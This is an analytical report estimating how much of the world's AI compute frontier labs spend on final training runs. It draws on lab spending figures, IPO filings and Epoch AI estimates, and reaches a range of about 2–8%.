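Until GPT-5, each new GPT model had taken far more compute than the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The $5 billion figure depends on how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years, but Epoch AI says spending still rose under other plausible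 assumptions.

Labs used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more from post-training by teaching models to reason through problems before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pretraining, with the same amount of post-training. The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between tests.

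OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run by using new post-training methods. According to Epoch AI, it didn't use them on a larger run, which could have produced an even better model, because it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to attempt and many experiments to find out what works, and both take longer with a big model. OpenAI needed a better product soon because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Scaling up post-training on a smaller model was the quickest way to get one. The smaller model may also have been cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

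Epoch AI has no inside account of OpenAI's decision, so its explanation is partly a reconstruction. But the explanation fits the pretraining results that OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which show how well each base model predicts unseen text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi finds little change on this measure in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years seems to have come from post-training.

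Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would require a larger total. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. That seems to have been right, since Axios reports that OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its largest training run. Pretraining had picked up again even before Astra. In April 2026 Brockman described GPT-5.5 as "a new base, as a new pre-train", according to the running news log *GPT 6*.

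### How fast the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a lower estimate of about 3.5, found by multiplying growth in spending (2.6 times a year) by growth in operations per dollar (1.35 times a year). Part of the difference may come from training runs getting longer, which some of the lower estimates leave out. Costs grow more slowly than compute because chips improve. If compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations each year, the cost of the largest run grows about 3.7 times a year.

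Individual models fit the faster rate up to early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, released in February 2025. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or almost exactly fivefold a year. Grok 4, released five months later, used less than 10% more training compute than Grok 3.

These figures describe the largest runs, which don't always produce the best models. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. A lab that fell behind the fivefold trend in those years could still have had one of the best models.

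### The 2026 models

Labs have disclosed very little about the runs behind their current models. There seem to be no public figures for the chips, operations or cost of training Claude Fable 5. The only clue is its score on a test of factual knowledge. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 does unusually well on this test, and that among models with published weights, larger ones tend to do better. Fable 5 may therefore be larger than any earlier public Anthropic model. But a larger model can take fewer operations to train than a smaller one if it learns from much less text.

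Google's training runs have long been hard to estimate. Epoch AI had figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though it based the second only on test scores, and it gave none for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro. Outsiders will have the same trouble with Gemini 4 unless Google publishes how many chips it used or how long the run took.

OpenAI has said slightly more about GPT-6 Astra, which it trained on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying they were Grace Blackwell chips. Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details with Stratechery.

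Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming that the run lasted 90–120 days and that each chip cost $2.50–3.50 an hour to rent. It gives no source for either assumption, but the rent looks right. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the site has 824 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about a million H100s, or about 400,000 Blackwell chips at 2.5 H100s each. At the going rate of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, each Blackwell chip would rent for about $2.35–3.50 an hour. The length of the run is harder to check, although 90–120 days is close to what Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5.

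This cost estimate may leave out much of the post-training. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that the company "pre-trained" on more than 100,000 chips. *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to reinforcement learning and alignment work as well as pretraining. If post-training took as many chip-hours as pretraining, the final run would have cost $1–2 billion. Since the estimate may already include most of the post-training, a fair range is $0.5–2 billion.

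Run backwards, the formula implies that 100,000 Blackwell chips at 15–35% utilisation perform about 3–9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90–120 days. That is similar to Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. If OpenAI used 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the speed of these chips, the upper figure is about 1.8 × 10²⁷. If the largest runs had grown four to five times a year from Grok 3, they would have reached 4–6 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026. Astra appears to fall well short of this, and post-training is unlikely to make up the difference because its utilisation is low. The largest runs may have been growing more slowly since early 2025, or Anthropic or Google may have done a larger one without disclosing it.

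The next training run could be much bigger. Huang says 400,000 chips are coming online for OpenAI's future work. Infobae takes this to mean one training run, which would fill roughly the whole Abilene site, but gives no start date or length. Using all 400,000 chips for 90–120 days, at the same rent per chip as Astra's, would cost $2.2–4 billion. At 25% utilisation, the run would perform about 2–3 × 10²⁷ operations with 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that with 8-bit. OpenAI could also split the chips among several smaller runs, experiments and customers, and its next flagship model would then cost far less to train.

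## How labs divide their compute

Two of the three factors in the formula for the training share describe how a lab divides its compute. One is research as a share of total compute, and the other is final training runs as a share of research compute. Enough information is public to estimate the research share for OpenAI and Anthropic. The only public estimate of the final-run share at a frontier lab is for OpenAI in 2024.

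### OpenAI

OpenAI rented nearly all its chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover practically all the compute it used. Epoch AI took totals from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over several years, so it had probably spent more than the $1 billion recorded. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the figure. Research compute in the broad sense, which includes training, then comes to $5 billion, or 74% of the $6.8 billion total. Inference accounts for the other 26%.

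Epoch AI then added up the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to March 2025. This window ends three months after the spending period because labs release models some time after paying to train them. The final runs cost about $480 million, which is 9.6% of research compute and 7% of all OpenAI's compute. GPT-4.5 accounts for about $390 million of this, or roughly four-fifths. The rest went on GPT-4o and its smaller version, the video model Sora Turbo, the first reasoning models and various updates. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1–5 × 10²⁵ operations. The middle of that range would cost about $50 million, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The low and high estimates for Sora Turbo differ by a factor of 100.

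The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI checked the totals against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion, and spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a believable margin of about 50%. The guess about the two years has only a modest effect, since final runs would be 12% of research compute without the doubling and 8% with a three-year period.

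GPT-4.5 affects the final-run share for 2024 much more. Without it, the share would have been about 2% instead of 9.6%, so the higher figure depends heavily on one very large model falling in that year.

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI calls roughly triple the 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget must have been about $17 billion. Half of that is close to the $9 billion OpenAI had projected for research. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the press obtained, also fit a $17 billion budget. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The match is loose, because OpenAI has other suppliers and may pay Microsoft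 for things besides chips.

Research fell from 74% of OpenAI's compute to about 50% in one year, even though research spending rose by 70–80%. Spending on inference grew much faster, from $1.8 billion to about $8.5 billion, as OpenAI served around a billion users.

Nobody seems to have published a 2025 figure for the share spent on final training runs. For OpenAI's share to stay at 9.6%, its final runs would have had to cost about $860 million out of $9 billion. The share probably fell, because GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which is already counted in the 2024 total. This is uncertain mainly because reinforcement learning may have cost more than outsiders think.

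There is no published split for 2026 either. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh estimated in July that inference was using about half of OpenAI's compute, if not more. If research gets the other half, that half is about $25 billion this year. GPT-6 Astra's final run, at $0.5–2 billion, would be 2–8% of that. OpenAI has released other models in 2026, so the share for all final runs must be higher, and could easily be around 10% again.

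### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their research compute in the process. Most of their models are public too, which makes it easier to estimate what the final runs took. Epoch AI put the two together and compared the results with OpenAI's:

| | MiniMax | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
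| Spending period | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | Jul 2024–Jun 2025 | 2024 |
| Model releases counted | Jan–Dec 2025 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | Spring 2024–Mar 2025 |
| Research compute | $141 million | $216 million | $5 billion |
| Final runs (share × research compute) | about $32 million | about $27 million | about $480 million |
| Final-run share | 22.6% | 12.3% | 9.6% |

The spending periods differ because neither company's accounts ran to the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the latest twelve months available and, as with OpenAI, counted models released one quarter later. The true delay between spending and release could be longer. If a company's research spending doubles every year, moving the spending period back another quarter would make the total about 16% smaller and the final-run share about a fifth larger, raising Z.ai's share from 12% to 15%.

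To get an error range, Epoch AI ran the cost calculation 50,000 times with different utilisations and prices. Each run used the same utilisation and price for all of a company's models, because Epoch AI reasoned that these depend mostly on the market and the period. This gives a wider range than varying them separately for each model, because a price that is too high for one model is too high for all of them, so the errors can't cancel.

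MiniMax's share also depends on a video model, Hailuo 02. Epoch AI had too little information to estimate its training compute precisely, and gives a median training cost of $18 million, with a 90% range of $5–51 million. It considers this plausible because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more. Leaving Hailuo 02 out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%.

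The 12.2% is too low, though, because the research compute still includes MiniMax's video experiments. If video took a third of research compute, in line with its share of revenue, the figure for everything else would be about 18%. So video explains some of the gap between MiniMax and the other two labs, but perhaps not all of it. The range also suggests how wrong the main figure of 22.6% could be. It extends about a factor of two either side of the median, and doubling 22.6% gives about 45%.

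Most problems with the accounts suggest that the final-run shares are lower. A separate Epoch AI dataset puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. The $141 million total covers those nine months plus the previous quarter, so the two figures are inconsistent unless they count different things. At the nine-month rate, a full year would cost about $190 million, and final runs would be 17% of that. Z.ai's $216 million covers only payments to outside suppliers, but the company also owns and leases some equipment. Its research compute was therefore larger than $216 million, and its final-run share was smaller than 12.3%.

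MiniMax and Z.ai both spent little on inference. In the periods the dataset covers, research took 79% of compute at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, which had revenue of only $27 million in the first half of 2025. These percentages are a poor guide to how a lab with a billion users divides its compute.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's stock-market filings give the most recent figures for any frontier lab. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, compared with threefold a year at OpenAI.

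Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion for 2025, three times the 2024 figure and more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses. Combining this with the totals and growth rates in the later filings gives a bill for each quarter:

| | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 0.9 | 0.4 | $0.40 |
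| Apr–Jun 2025 | 1.4 | 0.8 | $0.57 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 2.1 | 1.4 | $0.67 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 2.9 | 2.0 | $0.70 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 3.4 | 4.7 | $1.39 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 5.6 | 11.6 | $2.08 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 9.9 | 17.0 | $1.71 |

The early rows come from Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, which reports that compute fell from 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. The last row comes from the amended filing of 2 November, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The rows also agree with the rise of $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months of 2026 reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

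Anthropic's compute bill rose by nearly 80% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its capacity probably grew by less. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute rented at short notice, which Anthropic told investors costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was double the long-term price, the same chips on long contracts would have cost $2.5 billion, and the whole bill would have been about $7.4 billion. That would be a third more than the second-quarter bill, or somewhat more if the second-quarter bill also included short-term rentals.

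Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*, expect Anthropic to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity this year. At the going rent of $10–15 billion per gigawatt, 3.5 gigawatts would cost $35–52 billion a year, which fits the nearly $40 billion Anthropic is now paying.

### What Anthropic uses it for

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, with a notice on the cover that the information was incomplete and might change. The half-year accounts give total compute spending and the *cost of revenue*, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the rest of the split from those accounts:

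| $ billion | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | Filing |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | Filing (cost of revenue) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Tom's Hardware |

Paying customers used at most 44% of the compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. These are upper limits, presumably because the cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. Training, research and internal use rose from at least 51% to at least 66%. The *Financial Times* also found that about a quarter of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*. That article attributes the rest to research and training, which overstates their share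 because free users and Anthropic's own staff also use some of the compute.

Serving costs stayed low mainly because the compute required per dollar of revenue fell sharply. Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving customers for every dollar they paid in early 2025, and 15 cents a year later. In that time, revenue grew fourteenfold, research and internal use grew almost fivefold, and serving costs grew only 2.3-fold.

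Press reports had suggested a research share in between for 2025 as a whole. From these, Epoch AI estimated spending of $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on inference, which put research at 60%. Their total of $6.8 billion is about 7% less than the $7.33 billion in the prospectus. This error is fairly small for figures leaked before the accounts were final, which gives some reason to trust the similar reports about OpenAI.

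The $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of this use at customer prices overtook Anthropic's spending on staff, excluding shares, in April 2026, and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Some of the use is for research, including running experiments, preparing training data and carrying out safety audits, but Anthropic's sales and operations teams also use Claude.

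A rough calculation shows how large internal use may have become. If staff cost $150 million in April (4,500 people at $400,000 a year), Claude use worth the same amount would have needed about $22 million of compute, at 15 cents of compute per dollar of list price. That is about 1% of a monthly bill of nearly $2 billion. Growth of 250-fold in eight months means doubling every month, so by September internal use would have needed about $700 million, or a fifth of that month's bill. The staff cost and the steady doubling are assumptions, and the answer could be off by a factor of two or more. Still, internal use was probably a small part of the $5.93 billion in the first half of the year and may be a large part of the equivalent figure now.

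Anthropic also estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in the week of 13–20 July and AI-driven research and development about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The calculation above would put internal use at about 8% of research compute in July, which is lower than the 12% but of the same order of magnitude. One week is a short sample, and these categories can overlap with training, since a safety team may do some of its work on the flagship model during its final run.

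These figures don't separate out final runs, but the total limits what they could have cost. For final runs to make up most of the $5.93 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend about $3 billion on them in six months. If a large run costs $0.5 billion, that would mean six runs, which seems very unlikely. If it costs $2 billion, like the most expensive version of GPT-6 Astra, one and a half runs would be enough. Final runs probably made up a minority of the total at Anthropic too, but the accounts alone can't prove it.

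Research's share of compute has grown at Anthropic and shrunk at OpenAI. Dwarkesh thought in July that labs were already shifting compute toward inference, even though they would rather not, because a lab that uses most of its chips to serve customers looks as if it has stopped believing in better models. OpenAI has made that shift, but Anthropic didn't in the first half of 2026. Their customers may be part of the reason. Many of OpenAI's billion users pay nothing, while businesses that use Claude to write software pay a lot for each hour of chip time.

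The labs also count sales through other companies differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the compute, according to Epoch AI. Hindustan Times reports that these marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's 2024 figures presumably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs licensed OpenAI models for Copilot and its own cloud customers. If those chips counted as OpenAI's, inference would have taken more than 26% of the total in 2024. This difference can't explain Anthropic's low serving share, because Anthropic already counts the kind of chips that OpenAI leaves out.

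### Are final runs a minority everywhere?

All three companies with an estimate spent most of their research budget on something other than final training runs. They differ in size, country and business model, which makes a coincidence less likely. But only one is a frontier lab, the figures stop in 2025, and there seem to be no public breakdowns of research spending for Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs or SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's would be especially interesting because xAI built its first large models very quickly, and a young lab in a hurry might put an unusually large share of its chips into one run.

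The share also depends on what a lab decides to release. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4.5, its training run would have counted as other research, and the 2024 share would have been about 2%.

Measuring operations instead of dollars raises the share, because experiments usually have lower utilisation. Suppose final runs average 25% utilisation and all other research averages 10%:

| | Final runs' share of spending | Share of operations | Other research's utilisation at which final runs reach half |
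|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 21% | 2.7% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 26% | 3.5% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 42% | 7.3% |

At OpenAI, final runs could have performed most of the operations only if experiments and other research used their hardware extremely inefficiently. At MiniMax, utilisation in that other work would only have to fall to 7%, which is possible for a company that runs many small, short jobs. It is therefore quite certain that final runs are a minority of spending, and somewhat less certain that they are a minority of operations. Spending matters more for whether a lab could afford its next large run.

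Anthropic was short of chips, and when Claude Code became popular, it limited free use and raised some prices, as Muppidi and Huang report. Serving's low share of compute in early 2026 therefore reflects both customer demand and how much Anthropic was willing to supply. With enough chips to serve twice as many customers at the same cost per customer, Anthropic would have spent $4.76 billion out of $11.33 billion, or 42%, on serving. Training, research and internal use would have fallen to 52%, close to OpenAI's even split. Final runs would have taken a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute but the same share of its research compute.

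With more chips, Anthropic might also have done more research, since a shortage can limit both uses. Research took between half and two-thirds of compute at OpenAI in 2025 and at Anthropic in 2025 and early 2026. The range across the five labs is probably wider, so it would be a mistake to treat two-thirds as typical of a frontier lab.

### Why a lab behind the frontier might spend differently

MiniMax's video model is one possible reason for its higher share. Another is that it may be following leading labs. A leading lab has to test many ideas because it doesn't know which will work, while a follower can skip the ones that failed. Suppose the leader tests ten ideas at $10 million each, finds that two of them help, and spends $50 million on the final run. The final run is a third of its $150 million total. A follower that knows which two ideas worked tests only those and then does the same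 final run. It spends $70 million, 71% of it on the final run, and gets a similar model for less than half the price.

Followers can learn what works from published papers, rumours, or a leading model's behaviour. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. They can also train on a leading model's answers, a method called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million Claude exchanges, more than it alleged for either of two other Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Distillation can also raise the final-run share because the cost of paying for access to another lab's model may not appear in a lab's research compute, whereas a lab that generates its own training data has to use its own chips.

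Epoch AI calls this the catch-up explanation and considers it only suggestive. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, yet its share is close to OpenAI's. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which is a little evidence that Z.ai distils too, but GLM-5 could have learned this from AI-written text on the web. If Z.ai does distil, its low share is harder to explain.

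The theory has a weak point even without the Z.ai case, because it assumes that a follower's final run is as large as the leader's. Followers train much smaller models. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about $30 million on all their final runs in a year, less than a tenth of the cost of GPT-4.5 alone. A smaller final run lowers the final run's share of compute again unless experiments shrink in proportion, and some can't, because a new lab still has to test whether its own data and software work, whatever it has learned about other labs'.

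A single release can also change a company's share by much more than the three companies' shares differ. Including or excluding GPT-4.5 changes OpenAI's share about fivefold, while MiniMax's share is 2.4 times OpenAI's.

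## From the labs to the whole industry: calculating the share

The remaining factor in the formula is the frontier labs' share of the world's AI compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute each of the five labs was using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in *H100-equivalents*. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026).

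### How much compute each lab uses

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
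| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's part |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at its data centres |
| Total | 6.1 million | | |

If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the range for the total is about 5.2–7.5 million. Adding up the low ends and the high ends gives a wider range of 4.3–8.8 million, but the total would reach either extreme only if all five estimates were wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely.

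OpenAI's figure has the best support. The company disclosed using 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and divides the power by what each type of chip draws in a server. Epoch AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the disclosed power includes cooling and other overheads, in which case the total for 2025 would be just over a million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million, which is close to the power-based estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from power is 384,000 and the estimate from spending is 506,000.

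The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. About half of that probably ran Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less work per watt than Nvidia's latest. Epoch AI was troubled that Anthropic appeared to have about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity but a cloud bill only 42% as large. Anthropic's later filings partly explain this, as they show its bill tripling during 2025, to $2.9 billion in the last quarter. Epoch AI thinks Meta was paying $1.20–1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour on long contracts. At that price, $2.9 billion would rent an average of 0.9–1.1 million H100-equivalents over the quarter. Since the fleet was still growing, the estimate of 1.19 million at the end of December is believable.

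For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to work down from everything Google owns:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69% were installed and running. That makes 3.4 million.
2. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models took 35% of that half, mostly to run Gemini for businesses.
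3. It guesses that DeepMind took 57% of the other half, for research and for consumer products such as the Gemini chatbot.
4. DeepMind's part of the whole is then 46%, or 1.58 million.

Depending on the two guesses, DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's compute. If that were right, adding inference would probably bring DeepMind's total to over half of Google's compute, and little of Google's internal half would be left for search and advertising.

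The calculation for Meta is similar. Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about 74% of which were running, and Epoch AI attributes 52% of those to the lab, plus a small amount of rented compute. The 52% is the least certain number in the table, with a range of 33–80%. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would support its core business, and analysts thought 50–60% of its chips ran recommendation systems. Meta then hired heavily for the new lab and promised it leading levels of compute, so the balance may have shifted toward the lab by December.

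SpaceXAI's chips are the easiest to count because nearly all of them were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. The two sites had the equivalent of 554,000 H100s, and other sites and cloud rentals added perhaps 60,000.

### What uses the rest

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but some had not yet been delivered or installed. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were operating if chips take one quarter to enter service, and 12 million if they take two. The labs' 6.1 million was therefore 38% of the world's working AI compute in the first case and 51% in the second.

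The lower percentage is more likely. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks, although a chip may spend some time with a server maker first. Even if chips took two quarters to enter service everywhere, 51% would be slightly too high, because fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would have been running too. That would reduce the labs' total by roughly half a million and their share to about 47%.

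With 16 million chips in operation, about 10 million H100-equivalents were doing something other than frontier labs' work. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but its figures for the companies account for some of it:

- **Google's cloud customers:** up to 1.1 million. Some of this is already in the labs' total, because Anthropic rents TPUs from Google.
- **Google's other products:** about 0.7 million, for search, advertising, translation, maps and self-driving cars.
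- **Meta's recommendation systems:** about 0.8 million. These choose the posts and adverts that people see, and the largest are now transformers, the same type of model that runs chatbots.
- **Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI models:** up to about 0.4 million.
- **China:** about 1.6 million, if its share of working chips matches the 10% or so of the world's compute that has gone there since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

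These come to at most 4.6 million, so more than half of the remainder has no clear owner. Smaller AI developers and companies running models with public weights use some of it. Image and video generation, biology and robotics also need AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon both have teams building large models of their own, and nobody outside the companies seems to know how much compute those teams get. Even for the hyperscalers as a group, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says it is unclear whether cloud rental, internal labs or products such as recommendations use the most.

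### Multiplying the three factors

OpenAI and Anthropic spent between half and two-thirds of their compute on research, and final runs took roughly 10–25% of research compute at the three companies with an estimate. Putting these together with the labs' share of world compute gives:

- **Low:** 38% × 50% × 10% = 1.9%
- **Middle:** 44% × 57% × 16% = 4.0%
- **High:** 51% × 66% × 25% = 8.4%

All the final training runs of the five frontier labs therefore take about 2–8% of the world's AI compute. The middle line uses the geometric mean of each range. The share reaches either end only if all three factors are extreme together. If they vary independently, the likely range narrows to about 2.4–6.6%.

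| Factor | Where the range comes from | Effect on the answer of going from low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' share of world compute, 38–51% | Estimates for all five labs at the end of 2025 | 1.3 times |
| Research share of lab compute, 50–66% | OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic in 2025 and early 2026; assumed for the other three | 1.3 times |
| Final-run share of research compute, 10–25% | OpenAI in 2024, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2024–25; assumed for everyone else | 2.5 times |

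None of these is a direct measurement, but the first comes closest because it covers the right labs at a single date. The second is based on only two of the five labs. There is a little evidence for a third lab, DeepMind. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, and Epoch AI takes this as a weak sign that DeepMind used about a million H100-equivalents for research, which would be 63% of its total. Meta and SpaceXAI probably use a larger share of their compute for research, because far fewer people use their chatbots. Even if both used 80% of their compute for research, the average for the five labs would be about 63%, which is still inside the range.

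The final-run share is more uncertain than the other two factors combined, because the only frontier lab in the data behind it is OpenAI. If the right figure were 2%, as it would have been at OpenAI in 2024 without GPT-4.5, final runs would use only 0.5% of the world's AI compute. If it were 45%, double MiniMax's, they would use 11%. Both seem unlikely for five labs together, because one lab will often do a very large run in a year when another does not.

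The result is a share of chip time, and final runs' share of arithmetic operations is probably higher.

For a single lab the share is much smaller. OpenAI had 11–15% of the world's working AI compute in use at the end of 2025 and used about half of it for research. If final runs took 9.6% of that research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they would use 0.5–0.7% of the world total. If they took 25%, which is MiniMax's share rounded up, they would use 1.4–1.8%. The same calculation for Anthropic gives 0.4–1.5%, assuming 60% of its compute goes to research and 10–25% of that goes to final runs.

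Final runs look bigger when compared with a year's purchases than with all the chips in use. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so about 67 of every 100 chips running at the end of the year were new. If final runs occupied 4 of those 100 chips, they used the equivalent of 6% of the year's new AI capacity. The full range of 2–8% of all capacity becomes about 3–13% of new capacity. The share would be lower for the capital spending reported in headlines, which covers more than AI.

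### Checking the answer against other estimates

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives a higher figure. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop in which one company leads the field. For the period from July 2025 to February 2026, when the company trains one of its models, Dean puts its share of the world's AI compute at 9% and assumes that 40% of this goes to training runs. The company's training runs would then use 3.6% of the world's AI compute, which is 2 to 7 times the estimate above for OpenAI. For the next model, trained from April 2026 to March 2027, the figure is 5% (14% × 36%).

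Dean's forecast was close on the world's total compute and the leading lab's part of it. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents to be available worldwide in 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold. Dean also expected the leading lab to average a million over the year, and OpenAI's growth from 384,000 to 1.74 million implies an average of about 900,000. The disagreement is over how the lab divides its compute. Dean allots only 5% of the leading lab's 2025 compute to experiments and 20% to synthetic data, which leaves training runs with about 59% of what counts here as research.

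Dean's forecast puts training runs at 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, but Dean calls this part of the forecast exploratory. Epoch AI later reconstructed the split from budgets and released models, and put final runs at 7%. Dean may be counting large runs that never led to a release, which could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's reconstruction is better evidence for final runs, but Dean's figure is a reason to favour the top of the 2–8% range when counting every very large run, released or not.

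Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects the number and size of notable models trained each year, provides a second check. In its median scenario, training the 2026 models would need about 1 gigawatt of chips running all year. Dean expects the world's AI data centres to need 29 gigawatts in 2026, so training would use 3.4% of that power. In the most aggressive scenario, it would use 5 gigawatts, or 17%. The projection includes developers outside the five labs and leaves out unannounced models. It also assumes that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but they seem to have fallen behind that pace.

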